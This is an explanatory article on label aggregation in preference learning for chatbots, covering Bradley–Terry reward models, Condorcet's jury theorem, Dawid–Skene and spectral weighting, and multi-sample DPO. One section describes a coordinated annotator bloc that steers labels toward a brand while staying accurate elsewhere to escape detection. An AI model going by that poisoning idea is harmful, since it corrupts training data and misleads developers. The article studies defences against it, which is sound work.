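# Does Grouping Comparisons Protect Preference Learning from Noisy or Adversarial Annotators?

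## How models learn from comparisons, and what can go wrong with the labels

Developers train chatbots and other AI assistants partly on people's judgements of their output. After its first training, a language model can continue almost any text, but nothing in that training makes it helpful, and nobody knows how to write a complete rule for a good answer. Choosing the better of two answers is much easier. So developers show an annotator a prompt with two responses, the annotator marks one as better, and the process repeats tens of thousands of times. Training on such comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An AI model can also do the annotator's job, in which case it is called an AI judge.

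Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for much of the later work. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a summarizer on them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and extended the method to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow many kinds of instructions.

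Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had labeled at random. If every comparison had a correct answer and annotators erred independently at the same rate, 73% agreement would imply that an annotator's competence, the probability of a correct label, was about 84%. But annotators who make the same mistakes also agree, so a developer cannot work out how many labels are wrong from the agreement rate alone.

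### From comparisons to scores

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the comparisons to the training. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score, r, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The S-shaped function σ is the logistic function. An annotator has a 50% chance of preferring A when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1, and 88% when A leads by 2. The score difference is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers A. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score.

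A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out such a score. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a layer that yields a single number. They then adjust the network to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

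If the network scores the annotator's choice 2 points above the alternative, the loss is 0.13 and the comparison barely changes the network. If it scores the choice 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and the next adjustment brings the scores closer to the annotator's order. When the network has correctly put A 2 points ahead of B, a mistaken label for B therefore pushes the scores about seven times as hard as a correct label for A would.

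After training the reward model, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that does not need a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model. That score goes into the same Bradley–Terry loss, so the comparisons, including those with wrong labels, train the language model directly.

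### What "aggregation" can mean

In preference learning, "aggregation" refers to several different operations, and some of the disagreement about whether it protects against noisy or adversarial annotators comes from confusing them.

The most familiar kind of grouping is over annotators. Several annotators label the same comparison, and a rule, usually majority vote, combines their labels into one. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on the part of their data with enough overlap between labelers. The most common choice of three labelers matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons. Most InstructGPT comparisons also had a single labeler, "for cost reasons". AI judges make repeated votes much cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues,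 2026) took the majority of 32 votes from one judge model for every comparison.

Grouping over responses means that each side of a comparison is a set of responses, though there may be only one annotator. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, give the example of asking a model for a random digit. There is no reason to prefer a 3 to a 5, but a set of answers spread evenly over the digits is clearly better than a set full of sevens. Their version of DPO averages the scores within each set and compares the two averages, so one label covers the whole set.

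Training a reward model also pools labels across comparisons, in effect taking a vote, whether or not anyone plans it. Suppose 1,000 annotators each label a different pair, in which one response answers the question and the other dodges it, and 150 of them mark the wrong one. Each pair has only one label, but the reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. If it treats the pairs as alike, the best fit gives direct answers a reward about 1.7 higher than evasive ones, the natural logarithm of 850/150. The errors shrink this difference but don't reverse it.

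Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss is equivalent to finding the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the frequencies with which one response beats another in the data, with more weight on pairs that come up more often. If those frequencies fit the Bradley–Terry form, minimising the loss recovers them exactly given enough data. But these frequencies come from the labels, so they include every mistake the annotators made.

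Pooling also has practical limits. A large network can memorise single comparisons instead of treating similar ones alike, and then the similar ones don't correct a wrong label. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they had each contractor rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, all from one person in one sitting. When they shuffled these in with the rest as separate pieces of evidence, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the comparisons from a prompt together.

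### Three kinds of wrong label

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the annotator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as one of the model's assumptions, which it says often fail in practice. The amount of harm depends on the kind of labelling error.

An annotator at the end of a long shift may stop reading and click left or right at random. This produces random noise, meaning wrong labels that fall independently across annotators and comparisons. Researchers imitate it by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this with four public datasets in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. With 30% of labels swapped, which creates as many errors as random clicks on 60% of the labels, their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The models' confidence changed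 more, with predicted probabilities drifting towards 50%.

A crowd of annotators may instead share a bias towards long answers. Most of them read with care, but they lean towards the longer answer because it looks more thorough, even when the extra length is padding. This pushes many annotators' labels the same way on the same kind of comparison. In the summarization project, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones, but the model had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length cut that preference by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Not all of those five points are necessarily bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

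Coordinated annotators agree on their labels in advance to steer the result. For example, a group might always prefer whichever response recommends a certain brand of running shoe. If its members label everything else carefully, a check of their overall accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

The table shows all three with invented numbers for one comparison. A is the better response, and careful annotators choose it 70% of the time. B is longer and mentions the brand.

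| Who labels | Share choosing A in the long run | Fitted score lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators only | 70% | +0.85 |
| 30% click at random | 64% | +0.58 |
| Everyone is 25 points less likely to choose A, because B is longer | 45% | −0.20 |
| 30% always choose B | 49% | −0.04 |

If 30% of annotators are tired and click at random, they do much less damage than if the same 30% vote as a bloc. Suppose a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1. Random clicks average zero, so the typical size of their total grows only with the square root of the number of votes, while the total from careful annotators grows in direct proportion to it. With enough votes, the right answer will therefore emerge despite the random clicks. But the bias towards longer answers and the bloc's votes don't average zero. Their effect grows as fast as the honest signal, so collecting a thousand votes only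 makes it more certain that B is ahead.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a general formula for how biased annotators shift the labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators whose chance of choosing A has shifted by δ, the overall chance moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ, and averaging more labels does not remove the fδ term. The paper focuses on raters under psychological strain, whose effect on labels is so far a hypothesis. With the paper's illustrative values of 0.2 for f and 0.15 for δ, a 50% preference for A becomes 53%.

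Reinforcement learning can enlarge even this three-point change. In the ideal case, a score shift of Δ multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(Δ/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The move from 50% to 53% is a score shift of 0.12. Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05 in their main runs, which would multiply the odds by about eleven under this formula. Actual training only approximates the ideal case, so the figure shows how sensitive the process can be but doesn't predict the actual change.

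Designers can turn some shared biases into random noise. Many judges favour whichever response comes first, so Banerjee and colleagues shuffled the order across their 32 votes to make that preference help each response about equally often. Shuffling doesn't work for a bias about length, because a response is just as long in either position.

A shared bias mildly affects nearly all annotators, while a bloc is a minority whose votes are wholly predictable on the comparisons it cares about. A rule that limits how much any small set of annotators can change the result may contain the bloc's influence, but it does little against a bias that most annotators share.

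*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so in real data even honest mistakes are not spread evenly across comparisons. An automatic screening tool flagged 39% of the labels in one widely used human dataset as potentially noisy. A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong, though, because the tool can also flag labels on ambiguous prompts when nobody made a mistake.

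### The question at equal cost

Three votes on a comparison are usually better than one if the extra two are free, but they seldom are. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at 10 to 70 cents, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human example. At 50 cents a label, $15,000 buys 30,000 labels, enough to label 30,000 comparisons once each or 10,000 comparisons three times each. Based on the summarization figures, the first option gives 30,000 labels that match the researchers' view 72% of the time, and the second gives 10,000 that match it 77% of the time. It is not obvious which option trains the better model.

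The question is when grouping comparisons brings the trained model closer to the intended judgement than collecting one label per comparison at the same cost.

Two labeling schemes can cost the same without collecting the same number of labels. If good prompts are scarce or responses are expensive to produce, a second vote on an existing comparison is cheaper than a new comparison, which favors grouping. Annotators take longer to compare whole sets than to compare two responses, and the cost should include that time. Costs also differ with an AI judge. Banerjee and colleagues paid only one to two cents per example, which covered writing the conversation and collecting all 32 votes.

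"Closer" is best read as a claim about how responses are ranked. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that a reward model need only rank responses correctly, because any transformation of the true scores that preserves their order works equally well for later training. The natural test is therefore the model's accuracy on unseen comparisons, provided the test labels are better than the training labels. If both sets of labels had the same bias, a model would score higher for having learned that bias.

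*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which differ in whose judgement the labels are meant to reflect. Annotators may stand in for the designers, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues, who defined a good summary by their own judgement. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. A dissenting label is easiest to treat as noise when annotators stand in for the designers, but in the other two roles it may not be an error.

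Several positions compete over the answer:

- Advocates of several annotators per comparison rely on the jury theorem, by which a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, is more reliable than any one of them.
- Advocates of comparing groups of responses expect the errors about single responses to wash out when one label covers a whole set.
- Those who would rather label more comparisons once each reply that the fit pools votes anyway, so the money does more good on new comparisons.
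- Critics of grouping hold that a majority vote entrenches shared error, because it turns a common leaning into a unanimous label and discards the dissent that might have exposed it.
- Proponents of robust aggregation hold that averages and majorities are the wrong tools against coordinated annotators, and look for rules whose error stays bounded as long as the malicious share is limited.

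## The case for several annotators per comparison

Suppose each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time. With one label per comparison, three labels in ten are wrong. If nine annotators label each comparison and the majority decides, only about one in ten is wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this effect in 1785, and it is still the main argument for collecting several labels per comparison. Overlapping labels also let a developer check annotators against one another, estimate how reliable each one is and give more weight to the more reliable ones, without an answer key.

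### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states Condorcet's theorem for a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. One option is correct regardless of how the group votes. Each voter has the same probability p > 1/2 of choosing it, and voters are right or wrong independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with group size (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to 1.

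In preference learning the voters are annotators and p is their competence. The majority of n annotators is right when at least (n + 1)/2 of them are right, so its accuracy is a sum of binomial probabilities:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k annotators out of n. If three annotators are each right independently with probability p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784.

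| Competence p | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 9 annotators | 25 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.407 | 0.379 | 0.306 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 | over 0.999 |

The majority vote of nine annotators who are each right 60% of the time is more reliable than one annotator who is right 70% of the time. If 101 annotators are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. The first few votes help most, which matters when every label costs money. With annotators who are each right 70% of the time, going from one to three raises the majority's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and going from seven to nine raises it by 2.7.

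At p = 0.45 the theorem's conclusion reverses, and each extra pair of annotators makes the majority less likely to be correct. An annotator's chance of choosing the better response can fall below one half when, for example, the worse response is more polished and most annotators don't notice its mistake.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that covers both directions. Take an odd group of n = 2m + 1 annotators and add two more. The newcomers can change the outcome only if the margin was a single vote. If the correct response was ahead by m + 1 votes to m, they overturn it when both are wrong. If it was behind by m votes to m + 1, they rescue it when both are right. The change in accuracy is the probability of a rescue minus the probability of an upset:

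C(n, m) p^m (1 − p)^(m+1) × p² − C(n, m) p^(m+1) (1 − p)^m × (1 − p)²
= C(n, m) [p(1 − p)]^(m+1) × (2p − 1)

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, only the last factor can be zero or negative. It is positive when p is above one half, so extra votes raise accuracy. It is zero when p is one half, where extra votes change nothing, and negative when p is below one half, where they lower accuracy.

The majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the number of annotators, n, grows, by the law of large numbers. The share of annotators who are right has an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as n grows. Since p is above one half, the share becomes less and less likely to fall below one half. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its average, shows that the majority's error is at most 4p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²). This bound is very loose. For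 nine annotators at p = 0.7 it is 58%, while the true error is 10%. But the bound falls to zero as n grows, which is enough to prove that accuracy tends to 1.

### Annotators of unequal competence

Real annotators differ in competence, and Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that neither of the theorem's conclusions follows without the assumption of equal competence. If each new voter is better than chance but much less accurate than the last, the majority can become less accurate as the group grows and end up no better than a coin toss. They also report a remedy that suits annotation work, where a platform usually draws people from a large pool. If everyone in the pool is better than chance and the draw is random, the majority's average accuracy again rises with the size of the group.

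A better remedy is to stop counting everyone equally. Suppose that before the vote each response is equally likely to be the better one. When an annotator of competence p chooses A, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p). When the annotator chooses B, it divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each annotator has the weight

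w = log(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). Shapley and Grofman derived the same weights in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. Like Condorcet's theorem, the result requires independent votes.

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, compared with 0.85 at 70% and 0.41 at 60%. An annotator who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time has a negative weight. An annotator who is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, provided the developer reverses their votes.

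The weights can matter a great deal in a small group. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than the strong annotator alone. Under the optimal weights, the strong annotator has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong annotator and accuracy stays at 90%.

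### Estimating reliability without an answer key

To use these weights, a developer has to know how competent each annotator is. One option is to have experts label a sample and grade every annotator against it. If several annotators label the same comparisons, the developer can instead estimate competence without expert labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked out how to do this for patient records, where observers make errors and the true answers are unknown.

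Applied to comparisons, their method works as follows.

1. Guess the correct answer to every comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. For each annotator, count how often they chose A when A was better and how often they chose B when B was better. These rates form a small table called a confusion matrix. Count also how often A is the better response overall.
3. Use the rates to recompute the answers. For each comparison, multiply the overall share of cases in which A is better by the rate at which each annotator gives the label they gave when A is better. Do the same for B, then scale the two results so that they add up to 1. They are now the probabilities that A and B are better.
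4. Go back to step 2, using these probabilities in place of the all-or-nothing guesses, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method estimates that three annotators are correct with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and that A and B are each the better response half the time. The first annotator chooses A and the other two choose B. The product for A is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the product for B is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that A is better is therefore 80%, despite the two-to-one vote against it. Multiplying these probabilities is equivalent to adding the log-odds weights described earlier. The confusion matrix can also represent bias, such as an annotator's tendency to choose the first response whether or not it is better.

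Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, and Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that it can settle on an answer that no small change would improve but that is far from the best one. The result depends on the initial guess, so starting from a poor majority vote can lead to a poor answer.

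In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) ran the method on human preference labels, with "tie" as a third possible answer. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators. The average estimated reliability was 0.65, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Guessing among the three answers would give 0.33. A few annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

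The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels with DPO. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to difficult requests with those of an early GPT-4. Training on unweighted votes gave a win rate of 43.7%. The Dawid–Skene labels raised it to 45.4%, and giving more weight to comparisons where reliable annotators agreed raised it to 46.6%.

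Some of this gain probably comes from discarding comparisons. Under the estimated labels, 29% of MultiPref comparisons were ties, compared with 12% under unweighted voting, and the researchers left ties out of training. When they kept the unweighted votes but removed the comparisons on which annotators had reported the least confidence, the win rate was 45.2%, almost as high as with the Dawid–Skene labels alone. On another benchmark, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the estimated labels had a clearer lead over this filter, 37.5% to 36.1%. The full method didn't help everywhere, and with a Qwen model it lowered the DPO result on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%.

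Estimating reliability also requires data. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) studies AI judges that rate items on a scale. On a five-point scale, Dawid–Skene needs 25 rates for every judge, so a few hundred items leave only a few observations per rate. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the scale and needs only five numbers per judge. The accuracy lost by estimating those numbers shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of items, while the accuracy lost by treating unequal judges as equal stays the same. Weighting judges by reliability therefore improves accuracy only above a certain number of items, which is smaller when the judges differ more. The problem is milder for a choice between two responses, where Dawid–Skene has only two unknown rates per annotator.

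### The spectral method and Crowd-PrefRL

Parisi and colleagues found a way to estimate annotators' reliability directly from their pattern of agreement, with no initial guess. Three annotators are enough to show how it works. Suppose that each response is equally likely to be better and that each annotator is equally accurate whether A or B is better. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1. If two annotators err independently, the average product of their votes is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of choosing the better response. This average also equals twice their agreement rate minus one, so a developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers.

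Suppose the first and second annotators agree on 74% of comparisons, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The average products of their labels, coded as ±1, are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two that involve the first annotator and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. This is the square of 2p₁ − 1, so the first annotator's competence, p₁, is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.6 for the second and third annotators. The agreement rates would be the same if the competences were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, with everyone usually wrong. The developer has to rule that out by assuming most annotators are better than chance.

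With more annotators, the spectral meta-learner, as Parisi and colleagues call their method, uses all the pairs at once:

1. Compute the covariance of every pair of annotators' votes and arrange the results in a square table, or matrix.
2. Replace the diagonal, which holds each annotator's covariance with themselves and reveals nothing about accuracy, with values that fit the rest of the table.
3. Find the leading eigenvector, which here is the list of numbers, one per annotator, whose pairwise products best reproduce the table. If errors are independent and there are enough comparisons, each number is proportional to 2π − 1, where π is the annotator's average accuracy over cases in which A is better and cases in which B is.
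4. Multiply each vote by its annotator's number, add up the results and take the sign of the total as the label.

These weights approximate the log-odds weights linearly, and the approximation is accurate when competence is close to one half. An annotator with competence 0.9 counts four times as much as one with 0.6, but the best ratio is 5.4. The method therefore underweights very good annotators, and Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that it may fall short when one voter is far better than the rest. In their simulations, 100 classifiers with accuracies between 30% and 80% answered 600 questions. The spectral labels were significantly more accurate than the majority vote and were a better starting guess for Dawid–Skene. *StackingNet* applies the same calculation to the outputs of separate AI models.

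*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) brought the method into preference learning. The learners were simulated robots, and simulated annotators compared pairs of short clips of a robot moving. The annotators varied randomly in how closely they followed the true reward, how much extra weight they gave the end of a clip and how often they made accidental mistakes. Most erred on 15% to 40% of comparisons, close to the 12% to 37% an earlier study found in people.

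The researchers generated 100 random crowds at each of three sizes (7, 11 and 15 members) and had every member label the same pairs of clips. In about 90% of the crowds, the spectral labels had fewer errors than the majority-vote labels. The improvement was usually between zero and four percentage points at all three sizes, and it grew as the members' error rates became more unequal. In nearly all the crowds, the spectral labels were also more accurate than the best single member's.

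To find out whether such small differences affect training, Chhan and colleagues trained robots on three tasks using labels from two crowds of 15. They did ten runs per method and left out the two best and two worst. In one crowd, the spectral labels had about four points less error than the majority vote. Robots trained on them earned more reward in all three tasks, and in two tasks they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two sets of labels were about equally accurate, and the robots' results were closer. Chhan and colleagues suggest that the benefit compounds, because better labels improve the reward model, which shapes the behavior that the crowd compares next. That is plausible, but the clearest result comes from a single crowd picked for its large gap.

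The weights can also reveal a minority with different aims. In another experiment, 11 simulated users wanted a hopping robot to move forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights had opposite signs, so the method could separate the groups without prior information about them. This is a risk for a developer who wants a single label, because the method gives the minority negative weights and counts their votes in reverse, treating a different preference as a mistake.

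Every user in these experiments labeled every pair, which is unusual in real annotation projects. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, partly address this. They update each trainer's estimated reliability as feedback arrives and ask for feedback only where the learner is most uncertain. Their trainers were also simulated.

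### When a plain majority is already the best rule

All this machinery is unnecessary if a simple count gives the same labels. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when it does. They compared majority voting with an oracle, an ideal rule that knows the annotators' true error rates and how often each answer is correct. If all annotators make errors at the same rate e, below one half, and are equally good at recognizing both answers, the majority matches the oracle on every single item exactly when

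e < ν < 1 − e

where ν is the share of items for which the first answer is correct. The reason is that with an odd number of annotators the closest possible result is a margin of one vote. That vote carries evidence of log((1 − e)/e). The oracle overrules it only if its prior knowledge, log(ν/(1 − ν)), points the other way and is stronger. In one of the paper's simulations, three annotators were each right 70% of the time and one answer was correct for 80% of the items. The majority was right 78.6% of the time and the oracle 84.1%. With balanced answers and annotators who were right 90% of the time, both scored 97.1%.

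Developers can make preference comparisons meet this condition by shuffling which response appears first. The first response is then better half the time, so ν is 0.5. If the annotators are also equally competent and don't favor either position, no method of combining their votes does better than simply counting them.

Majority voting becomes less reliable when annotators lean toward the first response, especially in larger groups. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time when the first response is better but only 70% of the time when the second is. A vote for the first response is then weaker evidence than a vote for the second. With seven annotators, the majority is still the best rule, but with nine, a 5–4 vote for the first response slightly favors the second. Varying the order of the responses across annotators removes most of this problem.

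An earlier note, *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations*, specifies when the log-odds rule and the simple majority coincide for annotators of unequal competence. With three annotators, they coincide as long as no one's weight exceeds the other two weights combined. This condition holds for a group at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, but not for the group at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

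Purificato and colleagues also tested several methods on crowdsourced labels with reference answers. On 500 two-way questions with 20 labels each, majority vote scored 94.2%, and no other method did better. On 4,999 questions with five labels each, majority vote scored 88.7%, while the best reliability-weighted method reached 91.7%. Weighting seems to help most when items have few votes and the voters differ.

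Dawid–Skene's results varied widely between datasets. It had the best score on a set of 8,715 questions with three labels each, 94.0% compared with 90.5% for the majority, but it scored only 50.2% on the 4,999 questions, no better than guessing. Other weighted methods did well on those questions, so the problem was probably how the model was fitted rather than weighting itself. A developer who uses Dawid–Skene should compare its labels with the plain majority and investigate any large difference.

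### Independence given the true answer

Several of Condorcet's assumptions can be relaxed. Weights handle unequal competence, negative weights handle annotators who are usually wrong, and confusion matrices handle individual biases. The essential assumption is that annotators' errors are independent given the true answer. Among comparisons in which A is better, learning that one annotator wrongly chose B must not make it more likely that the next one will. Competent annotators' votes should still be correlated across comparisons, because they respond to the same truth.

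The binomial formula, the log-odds weights and step 3 of Dawid–Skene all multiply probabilities across annotators, which is valid only under this assumption. The spectral method also relies on it to estimate competence from agreement. Keeping annotators apart does not guarantee that the assumption holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence. Annotators of one comparison all read the same two responses, so they may be misled in the same way.

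In the summarization project, replacing one labeler with a majority of three raised agreement with the researchers' choices from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' errors were independent and the researchers were always right, agreement would have risen to about 81%, so the actual gain was a little over half the predicted one. Shared errors among the labelers could explain the shortfall, but so could mistakes by the researchers.

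## The case for comparing groups of responses

A developer can give one annotator more responses to read instead of adding annotators. The better model sometimes writes the worse answer, so an annotator is less likely to prefer the weaker model after reading five answers from each than after reading one.

### Training on a set with one label

DPO's score for a response, called its implicit reward, is β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the response's probabilities under the current and starting models and β is the strength of the drift penalty. To score a set, Wang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the responses' probabilities, so that a set's size does not affect its score. The logarithm of a geometric mean is an ordinary average, so the loss for multi-sample DPO (mDPO) is

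loss = −log σ(average reward of preferred set − average reward of other set)

With one response on each side, this is ordinary DPO.

They made the same change to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two responses widens, so training can go on widening the gap for a label the model has already learned. IPO aims for a fixed gap, c, and penalizes any distance from it. The multi-sample version (mIPO) is

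loss = (average log(π/π_ref) of preferred set − average log(π/π_ref) of other set − c)²

A few responses give only an estimate of a model's average, and squaring makes the estimate's errors inflate the loss. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each set's sample variance divided by the number of responses in it. They have no such correction for mDPO, but its distortion shrinks as the sets grow.

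Wang and colleagues trained a model to pick random numbers, a task that can only be judged across a set of responses. mDPO gave a more even spread than DPO 80% of the time, and mIPO beat IPO 95% of the time. The claim that grouping protects against noise is separate, because it concerns qualities that a single response can have, such as being correct or helpful.

### Why averaging helps, and when it backfires

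The argument for protection rests on a short remark by Wang and colleagues. Suppose one source of responses is better on average than another, and the responses are independent. Then the probability that the better source has the higher total over k responses increases with k and tends to 1.

For a worked example, let the quality of each model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let the better model lead by 0.5 on average. The difference between two averages of k responses then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(2/k). The better model's set comes out ahead with probability

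Φ(0.5 × √(k/2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose the annotator favors long answers and the weaker model writes longer ones, so the annotator overrates each of that model's responses by 0.8. The apparent gap is then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which replaces 0.5 in the formula.

| Responses per set | Better model wins, no bias | Better model wins, bias of 0.8 against it |
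|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 42% |
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 87% | 25% |
| 20 | 94% | 17% |

Averaging reduces random variation but leaves bias at its full size. Larger sets therefore make the labels more consistent whether averaging has removed noise or made a bias show up more reliably, and a developer who sees only the labels can't tell which has happened.

Comparing large enough sets of responses overcomes a bias that is smaller than the true gap between the models. With a bias of 0.4, the better model would win 53% of single comparisons and 62% of comparisons between sets of 20. If the bias exceeds the gap, larger sets favor the worse model instead. The threshold, where the bias equals the gap, corresponds to a competence of one half in the jury theorem.

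Independence matters here too, because a model that misreads a prompt may misread it in all 20 of its answers. If 30% of the variance in each model's quality comes from how well it handles the particular prompt, the 94% in the table falls to 73%. Larger sets cannot raise it above 74%, because the model that is weaker overall is better on the other 26% of prompts.

### The source-label experiment

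To test the idea, Wang and colleagues had two of Meta's models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, each write five responses per prompt. The prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for training chat models. The researchers always labeled the larger model's responses as preferred, without anyone reading the responses. They then trained the Llama 3 8B base model, first on example answers and then with mDPO or mIPO, using one to five responses per side. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the results.

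The models trained on sets beat those trained with ordinary DPO and IPO. Their win rates mostly rose with set size, although mIPO did not improve further with sets of five.

To test whether label noise explained the gain, the researchers had GPT-4o label the sets instead, with one, two and three responses per side. They used a fifth of the data to save money. With these cleaner labels, grouping gave no real advantage, though sets of two did slightly better than single responses. With the source labels, sets of two and three both beat single responses. Models trained on the source labels were worse than those trained on GPT-4o's labels, but the difference narrowed as the sets grew.

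This is fairly direct evidence that group comparisons reduce the effect of one kind of noise. But the noise came from labeling responses by source, not from human annotators who got tired, misread prompts or favored longer answers. A source label is wrong when the smaller model happens to write the better answer, and many of these errors are independent across responses, as averaging requires. The larger model was also better overall, so there was little bias for grouping to reinforce. And because GPT-4o was both labeler and judge, the condition Wang and colleagues call "noise-free" would not reveal GPT-4o's own biases.

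The benefit probably comes from how training uses the labels, because labeling a set by its source does not order the individual responses any better. In the unbiased example, 64% of the pairs across two sets are in the right order whatever the size of the sets. Suppose a model in training scores four preferred responses 2 points above their partners and a fifth, mislabeled one 2 points below. If DPO compares the five pairs separately, the mislabeled pair supplies 65% of the total push on the scores, because DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the model scores in the opposite order from the label. mDPO uses the average lead, which is 1.2 points, and pushes every pair equally, so the mislabeled pair supplies only 20%.

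The worked example also suggests that cleaner labels remove the advantage because grouping discards information about individual responses. An annotator who judges single responses perfectly orders every pair correctly. If the annotator instead judges perfectly which of two sets of five has the higher average, the single label matches the true order of only 68% of the pairs across the sets.

Grouping may be unnecessary when the noise comes from labeling responses by the model that wrote them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used one comparison for each of about 271,000 prompts, and the response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was always labeled better than the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4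 for the original labels. The paper also proves, for a simple classifier, that training on such pairs can succeed despite wrong labels if the preferred model is better on average and its errors don't reinforce the learner's own.

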